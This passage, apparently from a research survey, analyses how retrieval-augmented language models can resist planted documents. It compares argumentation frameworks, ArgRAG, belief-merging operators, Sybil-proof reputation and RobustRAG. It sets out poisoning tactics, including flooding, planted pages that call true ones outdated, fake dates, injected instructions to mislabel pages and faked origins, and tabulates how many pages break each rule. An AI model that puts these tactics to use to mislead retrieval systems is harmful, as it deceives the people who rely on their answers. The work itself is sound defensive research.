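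Aghaebe and colleagues compared this with Fusion-of-N, in which the model reads all the reviews and combines them while writing. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. Compared with Fusion-of-N alone, merging first raised the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, from 1.45 to 6.89 on coverage of the critics' opinions and from 1.18 to 6.42 on preserving the contrast between them. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, coverage barely changed (7.17 and 7.13) and contrast rose from 6.36 to 6.71. GPT-5's contrast score fell from 6.66 to 5.35. Explicit merging therefore seems to help most when a model is too weak to combine the reviews itself.

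The experiment tested the synthesis view, since there is no true verdict on a film's pacing to check the result against. It also used claims that are easy to express in logic. If the operator sums the distances and no constraint links the aspects, a positive-or-negative verdict on each aspect is the majority verdict of the critics who mentioned it.

Even here the translation lost information. Some reviews didn't mention all seven aspects, so their belief bases were incomplete, and a fixed list leaves out any point it doesn't cover. Factual documents would be harder to translate. If the extracting model shortens "Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan" to "Fuji is the highest mountain", it creates a conflict that wasn't in the documents. If it drops the dates from two pages about Amazon Web Services, a change of chief executive looks like a contradiction. Ordinary propositional logic also can't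 express words such as "reportedly", and the reasons a page gives for a claim are lost unless the system records them as separate statements.

The extracting model also has to read the documents before merging begins, so a planted page can mislead it at that stage. A postulate such as IC4 guarantees that the operator treats the bases it receives equally, but not that those bases match the content of the pages.

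## What changes when documents are treated as arguments?

Formal argumentation can treat a whole document as one argument and record only which arguments attack which, so nobody has to translate the documents into logic. Fixed rules then determine which arguments a reasoner can accept together. If one page names Everest and another names Fuji, these rules alone don't determine which to accept. Newer systems add supporting links and numerical weights, and one, ArgRAG, has outperformed ordinary retrieval in fact-checking tests. But those tests contained no planted documents, and an attacker may be able to influence both the links and the weights.

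### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a pair

AF = (AR, attacks),

where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of pairs (A, B), each meaning that A attacks B. The theory ignores the content of the arguments and uses only the pattern of attacks.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner may accept together, and a semantics is a rule for finding extensions. Dung's best-known semantics use these three types:

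- The grounded extension starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds any arguments that these defend, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

In the mountain case, the Everest page and the Fuji page attack each other. Both have an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. Each page can defend itself by attacking the other, so there are two preferred extensions, one containing only the Everest page and the other only the Fuji page, and both are also stable. Dung makes the same point with the example of Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker.

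Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but some have no stable extension. For example, if a framework's only argument attacks itself, a reasoner can accept nothing, and the empty set isn't stable because it doesn't attack that argument.

A system that used the grounded extension would reply that it didn't know the highest mountain, however many copies of each page it had retrieved. An attacker could therefore suppress a correct answer by adding one page that contradicts it. A system that used preferred extensions would have to report both answers or choose between them some other way.

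### How a tie can break

A third page can settle the conflict if it reports that the Fuji page is a hoax and nothing attacks this report. The grounded extension then contains the report and the Everest page, which the report defends. Dung illustrates the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." An attacker can use the same principle. If nobody has published a report of the hoax, a second planted page could dismiss every page about Everest as outdated, much as CorruptRAG's texts do. The grounded extension will then contain only the attacker's two pages, unless some other page attacks the second one.

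A preference between sources also breaks the tie. If the Everest page comes from a more credible source, the system can delete the Fuji page's attack on it. The Everest page then has no attackers, so the grounded extension includes it. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes one such system, Qlt-Arg. A model labels pairs of retrieved documents as supporting, contradicting or neither, and credibility scores set the direction of attack between contradicting documents. A language model then answers using all the documents, their scores and a list of the accepted ones, so the grounded extension doesn't determine the answer.

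The same procedure accepts Fuji if the preference is reversed, so the answer depends on where the preference comes from. Preferring recent pages gives the right answer about Garman, but it also favors a planted page with a false recent date.

Sometimes a system can draw a useful conclusion without breaking the tie. Suppose two recent pages name different people as the head of Amazon Web Services, and both outrank an old page that names Jassy. An undated page reports only that Jassy has left the post, so it and the old page attack each other. The grounded extension is empty, but there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the recent pages and the undated page. A system that accepts only what all preferred extensions share would conclude that Jassy has left, without naming a successor.

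### Support and strength

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) replaces the choice between accepting and rejecting an argument with a score. It has four parts:

Q = (A, Att, Sup, β),

where A is the set of arguments, Att contains the attacks, Sup contains the supports, and β gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1. The base score is the argument's strength before the system considers any others. A gradual semantics then computes a final strength σ, also from 0 to 1.

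Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, use a semantics called quadratic energy. For each argument a, it adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers:

E(a) = Σ σ(supporters of a) − Σ σ(attackers of a).

It then converts this total into a fraction between 0 and 1:

h = E(a)² / (1 + E(a)²).

Net support moves the strength up from the base score by that fraction of the distance to 1, and net attack moves it down by that fraction of the distance to 0. In symbols,

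σ(a) = β(a) + h × (1 − β(a)) when E(a) > 0, and σ(a) = β(a) × (1 − h) when E(a) ≤ 0. Strengths depend on one another, so the system starts from the base scores and adjusts all the strengths gradually until they settle. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) classes quadratic energy as a sum-based semantics, which means that repeated arguments add up.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that drinking coffee improves cognitive performance. Evidence 1 describes how caffeine enhances attention and speeds up reactions. Evidence 2 reports studies in which coffee improved attention. Evidence 3 reports research suggesting that caffeine doesn't improve reaction time and may even slow it. Two more passages, about coffee's other health benefits, are irrelevant. All base scores are 0.5.

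The published strengths fit a graph in which evidence 1 and 2 support each other, evidence 1 and 3 attack each other, and there is no link between 2 and 3.

| Argument | Net support E | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence 1 | 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Evidence 2 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Evidence 3 | −0.52 | 0.39 |
| Claim | 0.52 + 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.74 | 0.677 |

For the claim, h = 0.5476/1.5476, or about 0.354, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.354 = 0.677. The paper's figure shows 0.67. The scale isn't calibrated to how often such claims turn out to be right, so this isn't a 67% probability that the claim is true.

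A user who disagrees with the result can change the graph and recompute the result. If the user thinks the studies behind evidence 1 are poor and those behind evidence 3 are good, and sets the base scores of evidence 1 and 3 to 0.1 and 0.9, the claim's strength drops to 0.46. The system can also use the graph to explain its decisions, although one of the paper's sample explanations is puzzling. It attributes the rejection of evidence 3 to evidence 2, but the published strengths don't fit an attack between them.

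### ArgRAG's algorithm and results

ArgRAG judges whether a claim is true or false in five steps.

1. The retriever fetches five or ten documents. The claim and each document become arguments with a base score of 0.5.
2. A language model labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The system discards the irrelevant documents and links the others to the claim.
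3. The model lists pairs of documents that support or contradict each other, and the system links each pair in both directions.
4. The system computes the final strengths with quadratic energy.
5. The system accepts the claim if its strength is at least 0.5. If every document was irrelevant, it asks the model for a closed-book answer instead.

If one page supports a claim and another contradicts it, their effects cancel and the claim's score stays at exactly 0.5, which meets ArgRAG's threshold for acceptance. ArgRAG would therefore accept both that Everest is the highest mountain and that Fuji is, if it had one page supporting each claim.

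Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on public health claims from PubHealth, for which the system retrieved evidence from Wikipedia, and on political claims from RAGuard, with evidence from Reddit. The table gives accuracy with ten documents.

| Test | Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 73.5% | 83.8% |
| PubHealth | GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 72.2% | 85.5% |
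| PubHealth | GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 67.0% | 89.8% |
| RAGuard | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| RAGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 77.1% | 71.3% | 81.3% |
| RAGuard | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5% | 71.6% | 80.4% |

Much of ArgRAG's lead over plain retrieval on PubHealth reflects how badly plain retrieval did. With GPT-4.1-mini, plain retrieval scored 16.8 percentage points lower than using no documents, while ArgRAG scored 6.0 points higher. With the other two models, ArgRAG gained only 1.2 and 1.5 points over using no documents. That gain was more consistent on RAGuard, at 3.6 to 7.9 points. Systems that had the model write an explanation before giving its verdict still scored below ArgRAG, never exceeding 75.5% on either test.

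Some of ArgRAG's gain on RAGuard may come from discarding irrelevant documents. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RAGuard, reports that 72.5% of the test's 16,331 documents are unrelated to the claims they were collected for. When ArgRAG finds no relevant documents, it returns the model's closed-book answer without using the argument graph.

### Where the weights come from

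Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the uniform base scores with the retriever's scores, and accuracy fell. Those scores reflect only similarity to the question, and an attacker can write a text to raise them.

Accuracy was higher when the graph included links between documents than when it had only the links to the claim, particularly on RAGuard, although it also varied more across prompt wordings. Replacing quadratic energy with either of two other semantics made little difference, so the choice of semantics seems to matter less than which links the graph includes.

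Without those links or unequal weights, the method reduces to voting. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, adapted ArgRAG to questions about a person's habits, with five sources such as a planner, a diary and a fitness tracker. They treated each possible answer as a claim. A source that gave the answer supported the claim, and a source that gave a different answer attacked it. If N sources answer and n of them give a particular answer, its net support is

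E = 0.5 × (n − (N − n)) = 0.5 × (2n − N),

which rises with n, so the most common answer always wins. If three pages name Fuji and two name Everest, Fuji gets a strength of 0.6 and Everest 0.4.

In Yang and colleagues' simulated data, voting was right about 69% of the time, while choosing the best single source for each question was right 77.3% of the time. Voting did worse because several sources shared a bias and outvoted an accurate one. A method that learned each source's typical errors from labeled examples reached 80.3%. This isn't a full test of ArgRAG, since the adaptation left out the links between sources, but restoring them could strengthen the majority because agreeing sources would then support one another. Learning typical errors suits a fixed set of sources, such as a planner and a diary, but is less useful against a web page that an attacker has just created.

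### Attackers and the model that labels the documents

ArgRAG's 80% accuracy on RAGuard isn't an estimate of its accuracy under attack, because RAGuard's misinformation occurred naturally. Zeng and colleagues took 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, and collected Reddit posts about them. They counted a post as misleading if GPT-4 judged the claim wrongly after reading it. Such posts usually distort through framing or omission and rarely contain outright falsehoods. Their writers may have wanted to persuade other Reddit users, but they weren't optimizing their text to rank highly for a chosen question or to defeat a known defence. The dataset also has more supporting posts (2,685) than misleading ones (1,812), whereas an attacker can try to reverse that ratio for a single question.

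*ARBITRA* (2026), which extracts hackers' techniques from security reports, uses a QBAF to check findings that its component models disagree on. One of its design goals is resistance to adversarial content, on the reasoning that a false finding shouldn't survive without enough support from the report. This offers less protection when the attacker can also write the supporting text.

The arithmetic in a QBAF is deterministic, but a language model supplies the links, and the kinds of text that lead it to wrong answers can also make it mislabel a link. When Zeng and colleagues gave models only misleading posts, all eight fell below 50% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 74.5% without documents to 36.0%. The posts were selected for having misled GPT-4, so a drop was likely, but it wasn't confined to OpenAI's models. Some models treated an opinion as a fact, or saw a contradiction between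 statements about different years. In an argument graph, the second mistake would create an attack between two true documents.

ArgRAG also puts all the documents into the same labeling prompt, so a planted page could affect the labels of genuine pages, for example if it describes them as outdated or contains an instruction to mark them irrelevant. Labeling each document separately against the claim would reduce this risk, but the model would still have to read documents together to find the links between them.

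### Arguments from the model's own knowledge

ArgRAG gives every claim a base score of 0.5, whatever the model knows about it. Zhu and colleagues leave adding the model's own knowledge to the graph for future work. One simple way would be to use the model's closed-book confidence as the base score. If that confidence were 0.95 for the Everest claim, one contradicting page with a strength of 0.5 would lower the claim's score to 0.76, and two such pages would lower it to 0.475, just below the threshold.

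An earlier system, ArgLLMs, does use the model's own confidence. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a model write one argument for a claim and one against it, without retrieving any documents. In a deeper version, the model also wrote an argument for and against each of these. It then rated every argument, and a semantics called DF-QuAD computed the claim's final strength. With one supporter of strength s and one attacker of strength t, where s is larger, the formula is

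σ = β + (1 − β) × (s − t).

One example is the claim that Spain once banned the astronomer Kepler's works. The model rated the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. If the claim's base score was 0.7, its final strength is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.745, which rounds to the published 0.75.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 500 claims from each of three sets, covering common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy with one argument on each side.

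| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| ArgLLM, claim's base score fixed at 0.5 | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, claim's base score set by the model | 81% | 74% | 71% |

The model's initial confidence in the claim added 7 to 9 points, and the arguments alone did worse than asking the model directly on all three sets. The main benefit of ArgLLMs is therefore that people can inspect and correct the reasoning. Freedman and colleagues prove that adding an argument on the claim's side, or raising the base score of an existing one, never lowers the claim's strength.

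An ArgLLM retrieves nothing, so it is safe from planted pages but can't learn that Garman has replaced Jassy. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) can build the graph from user-supplied documents, which allows updates but also lets in false documents. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains models to write and score arguments, and adds "Uncertain" to the possible verdicts. "Uncertain" would be a better verdict for an evenly balanced graph than ArgRAG's automatic "true".

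ArgLLMs and ArgRAG both judge individual claims, so to answer an open question they would need a list of candidate answers and a graph for each. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes both as prototypes that work in constrained settings.

### ArbGraph and conflicts between single claims

A system that treats a whole page as one argument can't represent a page that is right about one thing and wrong about another. *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split the retrieved documents into single factual claims. The system discards claims that are barely relevant to the question and merges those that say the same thing, so that a paraphrase isn't counted as independent confirmation. A model then labels pairs of similar claims as supporting, contradicting or neutral.

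Each claim has a credibility score p between 0 and 1. In every round, the system picks the three most important contradictions, using the formula

I = (p₁ + p₂) / (1 + |p₁ − p₂|),

which favors pairs of claims that are both credible and closely matched. A language model reads the two claims along with the claims that support them, and either picks a winner or declines to decide. The system adds 0.8 to the winner's log-odds and subtracts 0.8 from the loser's. At the end, it passes on only claims with a credibility of at least 0.3. A claim that started at 0.5 would survive one defeat, at 0.31, but not a second, at 0.17.

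ArbGraph organizes conflicting claims in a graph and uses a language model to judge between them. This is more flexible than a fixed formula because the model can recognize when two claims don't really conflict. In one example, one document stated that the United States had joined the East Asia Summit, while another reported that its president had skipped a meeting. Plain retrieval led to the wrong conclusion that the country wasn't a member, while ArbGraph answered correctly. But because the model judges claims by reading text, it may also be misled by planted text that makes a claim appear newer or more authoritative.

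Niu and colleagues tested ArbGraph on long answers based on Wikipedia. With a small Qwen model, its answers covered 83.3% of the expected facts, compared with 63.5% for plain retrieval and 79.2% for the best competing method. Coverage fell to 66.1% when they removed the graph and treated the claims as independent. They also checked 200 of the relation labels by hand and found about 96% correct. At that accuracy, an ArgRAG graph with ten relevant documents would have about two wrong labels out of 55, ten for the links to the claim and 45 for the pairs of documents. The hand-checked claims came from ordinary retrieval, and a labeling model would probably make more mistakes on text written to confuse it.

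## Which rules withstand an attacker who writes many documents?

Even if a model labels every document correctly, an attacker can defeat a rule that counts documents by writing enough of them. A rule that ignores the number of documents resists this attack, but a single dissenting document stops it from giving an answer. No rule that works from text alone can avoid this trade-off, because an attacker could take any set of documents that would convince it of a true update and write an equivalent set for a false one.

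### When does a source gain by lying?

Logicians have mostly studied a simpler kind of manipulation, in which each source submits one belief base and may lie about it. A merging operator is strategy-proof if no source can get a result it likes better by misreporting its beliefs. To make this precise, Everaere and colleagues use a satisfaction index i(K, K′), a number that measures how well a merged base K′ suits a source whose true base is K. An operator Δ is strategy-proof for an index if there is no constraint μ, no profile E of other sources, and no pair of a true base K and a false base L for which

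i(K, Δμ(E ⊔ {L})) > i(K, Δμ(E ⊔ {K})).

They concentrate on three indexes:

- The weak drastic index is 1 if the merged result is compatible with the source's base, and 0 otherwise.
- The strong drastic index is 1 if the merged result implies the source's base, and 0 otherwise.
- The probabilistic index is the share of the worlds in the merged result that the source's base allows.

Marie, one of the three friends planning a holiday, can benefit from lying. With the Hamming distance and the sum, the merged result contains two short holidays that suit her and a long one at the seaside that doesn't. Suppose she hides that she would also accept a long holiday with both seaside and mountains. The long seaside holiday is then two steps away from anything she claims to accept, instead of one. Its total distance rises from 1 to 2, which leaves only the two short holidays in the result. Her strong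 drastic index rises from 0 to 1 and her probabilistic index from 2/3 to 1, while her weak drastic index was already 1. She lost nothing by lying, because the option she hid already had a total of 2 and wasn't going to win.

The same lie fails with the drastic distance. Marie's base doesn't allow the long seaside holiday, so the holiday's distance from her base is 1 whatever else she claims to accept. Everaere and colleagues prove that this protection holds in general and that most other operators lack it. A base is complete if it allows exactly one world.

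| Operator | Weak drastic index | Strong drastic index | Probabilistic index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance with the sum, max or leximax | Strategy-proof | Strategy-proof | Strategy-proof |
| Hamming distance with the sum | Only if the source's base is complete, or there are two sources and no constraint | Same as for the weak index | Only if the source's base is complete |
| Hamming distance with leximax | No | Only with two sources, no constraint and a complete base | No |
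| C1 | Strategy-proof | Strategy-proof | No |
| C4 | No | No | No |

Distance-based merging therefore offers no general guarantee against manipulation, and its resistance depends heavily on the choice of distance. Leximax is easier to manipulate than the sum because it is designed to keep the result close to every source, so a small change in one base can shift the whole result.

Perhaps surprisingly, some useful merging operators prevent sources from gaining by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a voting rule chooses a single winner from three or more options, every option can win, and no voter is a dictator, then some voter can sometimes gain by lying. Merging can avoid this because each source only divides the worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the result may contain several worlds. Merging with the drastic distance and the sum is close to approval voting,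 in which people vote for as many candidates as they like.

Under any distance-based operator, no source gains on these three indexes by claiming to believe less than it does. Under the sum, a source that can improve either drastic index by lying can do so by overstating its beliefs, as Marie did when she ruled out a holiday she would have accepted. Someone writing a web page does the same by leaving out their doubts.

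A source may also gain by changing how it divides its statements. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2004), in *On Merging Strategy-Proofness*, give an example in which Pierre wants to go to a restaurant but not a film, Marie doesn't want the restaurant, and Alain wants at least one of the two. If Pierre submits "restaurant" and "no film" as separate statements, C4 gives him what he wants. If he joins them into one statement, C4 leaves open whether the friends go to the restaurant or the film. A planted page could gain weight in the same way by breaking one claim into many short sentences.

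These guarantees also depend on the attacker's goal. Everaere and colleagues tried a fourth index, which gives partial credit for a result close to the source's base. Under this index, neither the drastic nor the Hamming distance was strategy-proof when combined with sum or leximax, even with only two sources and complete bases. An attacker may also want only to suppress the right answer, and none of the four indexes measures success at that.

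### One source, many documents

In the mountain case, each page names exactly one mountain, so every base is complete. The sum is then strategy-proof with any distance, so a simple majority vote is strategy-proof. An attacker with only one page who wants the answer to be Fuji can do no better than to name Fuji.

But the theorems give each source one base. They compare the result of one report with the result of a different report from the same source. An attacker who floods the system is comparing

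Δμ(E ⊔ {K}) with Δμ(E ⊔ {K, K, …, K}),

and strategy-proofness has no bearing on that comparison. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Disjunctive Merging*, show that the drastic distance with the sum satisfies the majority postulate, under which enough copies of a view will impose it. The operator with the best record against lying is therefore certain to give way to flooding.

They also propose quota operators, which do somewhat better. If all the sources agree, the result is whatever they agree on. Otherwise, the operator keeps every world that at least k sources allow. Quota operators are strategy-proof for all three main indexes, but with a fixed k they don't generally satisfy the majority postulate. If the quota is two and three honest pages name Everest, no number of injected pages can remove Everest from the result. But once two injected pages name Fuji, the operator keeps both answers.

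Setting the quota too high is worse. With a quota of four, the three honest pages fall short, and four injected pages make Fuji the only answer. If n is the number of injected pages and h the number of honest ones, the operator returns Everest alone in a conflict only when

n < k ≤ h.

Whoever sets the quota therefore has to know roughly how many honest pages the system will find and how many an attacker can plant. Setting it as a share of all sources, such as half, doesn't help, because every injected page then reduces the honest pages' share and the majority postulate applies again.

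Researchers on voting have studied this problem directly. A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues first worked on the idea for internet auctions, where one bidder can bid under several names. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out exactly which voting rules have this property if they also treat all voters alike, treat all alternatives alike, and never reward a voter for staying away. The rules may use chance, and all of them have the same form:

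1. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an alternative at random.
2. Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote prefers the same one of the two, that alternative wins. If the votes disagree, the rule flips a fair coin.

Suppose that Everest and Fuji are the only possible answers and that the fixed probability in step 1 is zero, which makes the rule as responsive as it can be. Given three honest pages, the best available rule then always answers Everest. Adding one injected page supporting Fuji cuts the chance of a right answer from 100% to 50%, and adding a hundred more doesn't change it further.

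Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that such negative results assume extra votes cost nothing, and they study what happens when votes do have a cost. Planted pages also cost something, but language models have made them cheap to write, so most of the expense must come from getting a page into the retriever's top results or setting up a site that looks separate from the others.

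### Why some trust has to come first

In a Sybil attack, an attacker creates many false identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that without a central authority these attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. One remedy is for a trusted agency to certify participants' identities.

Another common approach weights each source by its reputation, calculated from a network of links showing who vouches for whom. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule is sybilproof. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on which source is which. It is sybilproof if nobody can improve their standing by creating false identities.

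An attacker could duplicate the entire network of honest sites, including the links among them. The false encyclopedia in the copy would then have the same pattern of links as the real one, so a symmetric rule would have to give both the same score. The attacker, who started with an obscure site, would now control one that ranks as high as the best in the network. A symmetric rule can avoid this only by giving every site the same score. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, notes that nobody can manipulate a constant score, but that it is also useless.

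An asymmetric rule avoids the copying attack by starting from one or more sources that the system already trusts. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such rules are sybilproof when scores are based on paths or flows through the network. In the maximum-flow version, each link is like a pipe with limited capacity, and a site's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the trusted source. No honest site links to the copied network, so nothing flows there and the false encyclopedia scores zero. If the attacker persuades some honest sites to link to one of the false ones, the combined capacity of those links limits the score of every site behind them.

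Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) observe in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that under maximum flow, no false identity can score higher than the attacker who made it, but the identities' combined score can still grow without limit. If ten false sites each inherit a score of 1 and a retrieval system adds up their votes, the attacker has ten votes. To prevent this, the system has to measure the flow to all the voters at once, so that voters behind one narrow link share its capacity.

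Other designs accept some manipulation and limit its effects. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) limits what an attacker can gain from false identities, again with scores calculated from a trusted starting point. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) limits the damage that each malicious user can do, which is less reassuring where one person can easily pose as many users.

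In a retrieval system, the starting point could be a list of publishers whose identity the system can check. It could also be the model's own knowledge, which may be out of date but which an attacker who can only plant documents can't alter or duplicate.

### Three honest documents against n injected ones

The table below applies the rules to a simple attack. The system retrieves three honest documents naming Everest and n injected documents that only state the false answer, Fuji. Where a rule uses the model's own knowledge, the model favors Everest. The Bayesian rows assume 95% confidence and a likelihood ratio of 4 per document, as before. For quadratic energy, the method ArgRAG uses to score arguments, every document has a strength of 0.5 and no documents are linked.

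The last column gives the number of pages needed to change the answer in the update case. Here the model's own answer is that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services, and the search returns only new pages naming Matt Garman.

| Rule | Everest stops being the only answer | Fuji becomes the answer | Pages needed for Garman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest document wins (AGM revision) | n = 1, if it comes last | n = 1, if it comes last | 1 |
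| Own knowledge always wins | Never | Never | No number is enough |
| Majority of documents | n = 3 (tie) | n = 4 | 1 |
| Majority, with a vote for the model's own answer | n = 4 (tie) | n = 5 | 2 |
| Quota of two documents | n = 2 | Never | 1 |
| Unanimity, otherwise a coin flip | n = 1 | Half the time from n = 1 | 1 |
| C1 or grounded semantics | n = 1 | Never | 1 |
| C1 or grounded semantics, with the model's own answer as a source | n = 1 | Never | No number is enough |
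| Quadratic energy, base score 0.5 | n = 3 | n = 3 alongside Everest, n = 4 alone | 1 |
| Quadratic energy, base score 0.1 for the answer the model rejects | n = 5 | n = 5 | 2 |
| Bayes, documents counted as independent | n = 6 | n = 6 | 3 |
| Bayes, 5% chance of flooding | Never | Never | 5 |

The majority rows also apply to merging with the sum or leximax. C1 and the grounded extension never accept Fuji, but they would be the easiest rules to beat for an attacker who only wants to stop the system from saying Everest.

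For quadratic energy, the net support for the Fuji claim is E = 0.5 × (n − 3). At n = 3 this is zero, so the claim keeps its base score of 0.5, which is just enough for acceptance. With a base score of 0.1, the claim reaches 0.28 at n = 4 and 0.55 at n = 5. An even lower base score would not prevent acceptance at n = 5, because E is then 1, which moves the score halfway from its starting value to 1. Even a base score of zero rises to exactly 0.5, so five injected documents are enough however sure the model is that Fuji is wrong.

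Bayes' rule has no such ceiling. If the documents count as independent, each with likelihood ratio LR, Fuji takes the lead when

n > h + log(prior odds) / log(LR).

The last term is about 2.1 at 95% confidence and about 5 at 99.9%, so the attacker must inject eight documents at the higher confidence instead of six. The number of documents needed therefore grows more slowly than the model's odds, which rise about fiftyfold, from 19:1 to 999:1.

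Assuming three honest documents is also optimistic, since Lu and colleagues' Natural Questions database held only about one per question. With one honest document, a majority vote gives Fuji at n = 2 and the independent Bayesian rule does so at n = 4. With no honest documents, C1, the grounded extension and the quota rule all accept Fuji from a single injected page, because nothing contradicts it. Adding the model's own answer as a source makes C1 and the grounded extension suspend the answer instead. The Bayesian rule with an allowance for flooding narrowly favors Fuji at n = 5.

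Real attackers also do more than make bare claims. If an injected page dismisses the honest pages as outdated and nothing in the graph attacks the injected page, the grounded extension includes Fuji after all. A Bayesian system that assigned some probability to a recent change in the answer would be in the same position as if there were no honest documents.

### What resistance costs in the update case

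The same thresholds apply to true updates. Suppose the search for the head of Amazon Web Services returns three outdated pages naming Jassy, and the rule treats them like the honest pages about Everest. The table's third column then also gives the number of new pages needed to correct the answer. A majority vote would need four pages naming Garman, and the independent Bayesian rule would need six. With the 5% allowance for flooding, no number of pages would be enough. Giving old pages less weight would make correction easier, but an attacker can fake dates.

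A designer can choose how many pages from unknown writers it takes to overturn an answer, and can try to make each page hard to plant. But a rule that receives only text can't be used to distinguish planted pages from pages reporting a real change, so both need the same number of pages to overturn an answer.

Rules that ignore how many documents support each answer resist flooding, but they lose truth-tracking, the property that more independent evidence makes the right answer more likely. Suppose nine honest, independent writers each have an 80% chance of being right, and there are two possible answers. A majority vote is right 98% of the time. C1 gives the right answer only when all nine writers agree on it, which happens 13% of the time, and otherwise it almost always leaves the question open. As the number of writers grows, the majority vote becomes more accurate, while C1's chance of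 giving the right answer approaches zero.

Even without an attacker, a rule that suspends judgment at any conflict would leave unanswered about a quarter of the questions that Liu, Ning and colleagues searched on Google, because honest sources also disagree.

Using the model's own knowledge increases the number of pages needed for both an attack and a legitimate update. Counting the model's answer as one vote adds one page to both. In the independent Bayesian rule, 95% confidence adds two pages to both, compared with a rule that starts from even odds. This tradeoff is good for the heights of mountains, where the model is nearly always right and new discoveries are rare. It is much worse for company executives, but lowering the model's confidence there also helps the attacker.

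### Grouping documents by origin

A system can better approximate a count of independent sources by grouping documents that share a website, an author or much of their wording, and giving each group one vote. An attacker who puts fifty pages on one site then gets one vote, and three honest sites outvote them. In the table, n becomes the number of groups instead of the number of pages.

The attacker can respond by faking the origins. Registering several domain names is cheap, anyone can invent a byline, and a language model can reword the same claim so that no two pages look alike. Technical checks on identity don't solve this. A website's security certificate can establish that a page came from a given domain, but not that two domains have different owners. Without an authority that knows who controls each site, the system faces the problem that Douceur described.

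Grouping can also weaken the honest side. If three pages supporting Everest all repeat the same encyclopedia entry, a system that groups by wording would correctly count them as one source. Two injected pages with different wording and different domains would then win two to one, although a plain count of documents would have favored Everest three to two. Honest sites have no reason to hide their copying, so better copy detection hurts them more than it hurts an attacker who disguises it.

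The Bayesian allowance for flooding limits the pages' combined weight without working out which ones belong together, so an attacker can't get around the limit by faking their origins. But the limit is just as strict for fifty newspapers that independently report a new chief executive, unless the system has some reason to believe they are separate.

Verified identity can supply that reason. If the system can confirm that a page naming Garman is on Amazon's own website, it can give that page enough weight to replace Jassy as the answer at once, while keeping the limit on pages from unknown sites. One page is then enough for the true update, and an attacker would have to break into Amazon's site to imitate it. This is the asymmetric starting trust that Cheng and Friedman's result requires, and the usual difficulty is deciding which sources to trust on which subjects. Authenticity isn't enough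 by itself, since a genuine Wikipedia page can still contain a sentence that an attacker added that morning.

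## What do certified defences prove, and on what assumptions?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, usually a number of injected documents, can do more than a stated amount of harm. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. RobustRAG, the first such defence for text-generating retrieval systems, has a proof about the answer itself. Several newer methods have weaker proofs, which cover only the system's choice of documents and assume conditions that ordinary search results often fail to meet.

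### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues first posted in 2024, uses a strategy they call isolate-then-aggregate. In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one planted page can change how it reads the rest. RobustRAG splits the k retrieved passages into groups of neighbors in the ranking and has the model answer from each group separately. By default each group holds one passage, so ten passages produce ten answers, and a planted passage can change only one of them. Even if the planted passage claims that all the others are outdated, the model doesn't see that claim when it answers from them.

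The system then has to combine the answers. Counting votes works for multiple-choice questions, but in free text "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of RobustRAG's two solutions counts keywords:

1. The model answers from each group, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. Let n be the number of groups that produce an answer.
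2. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.
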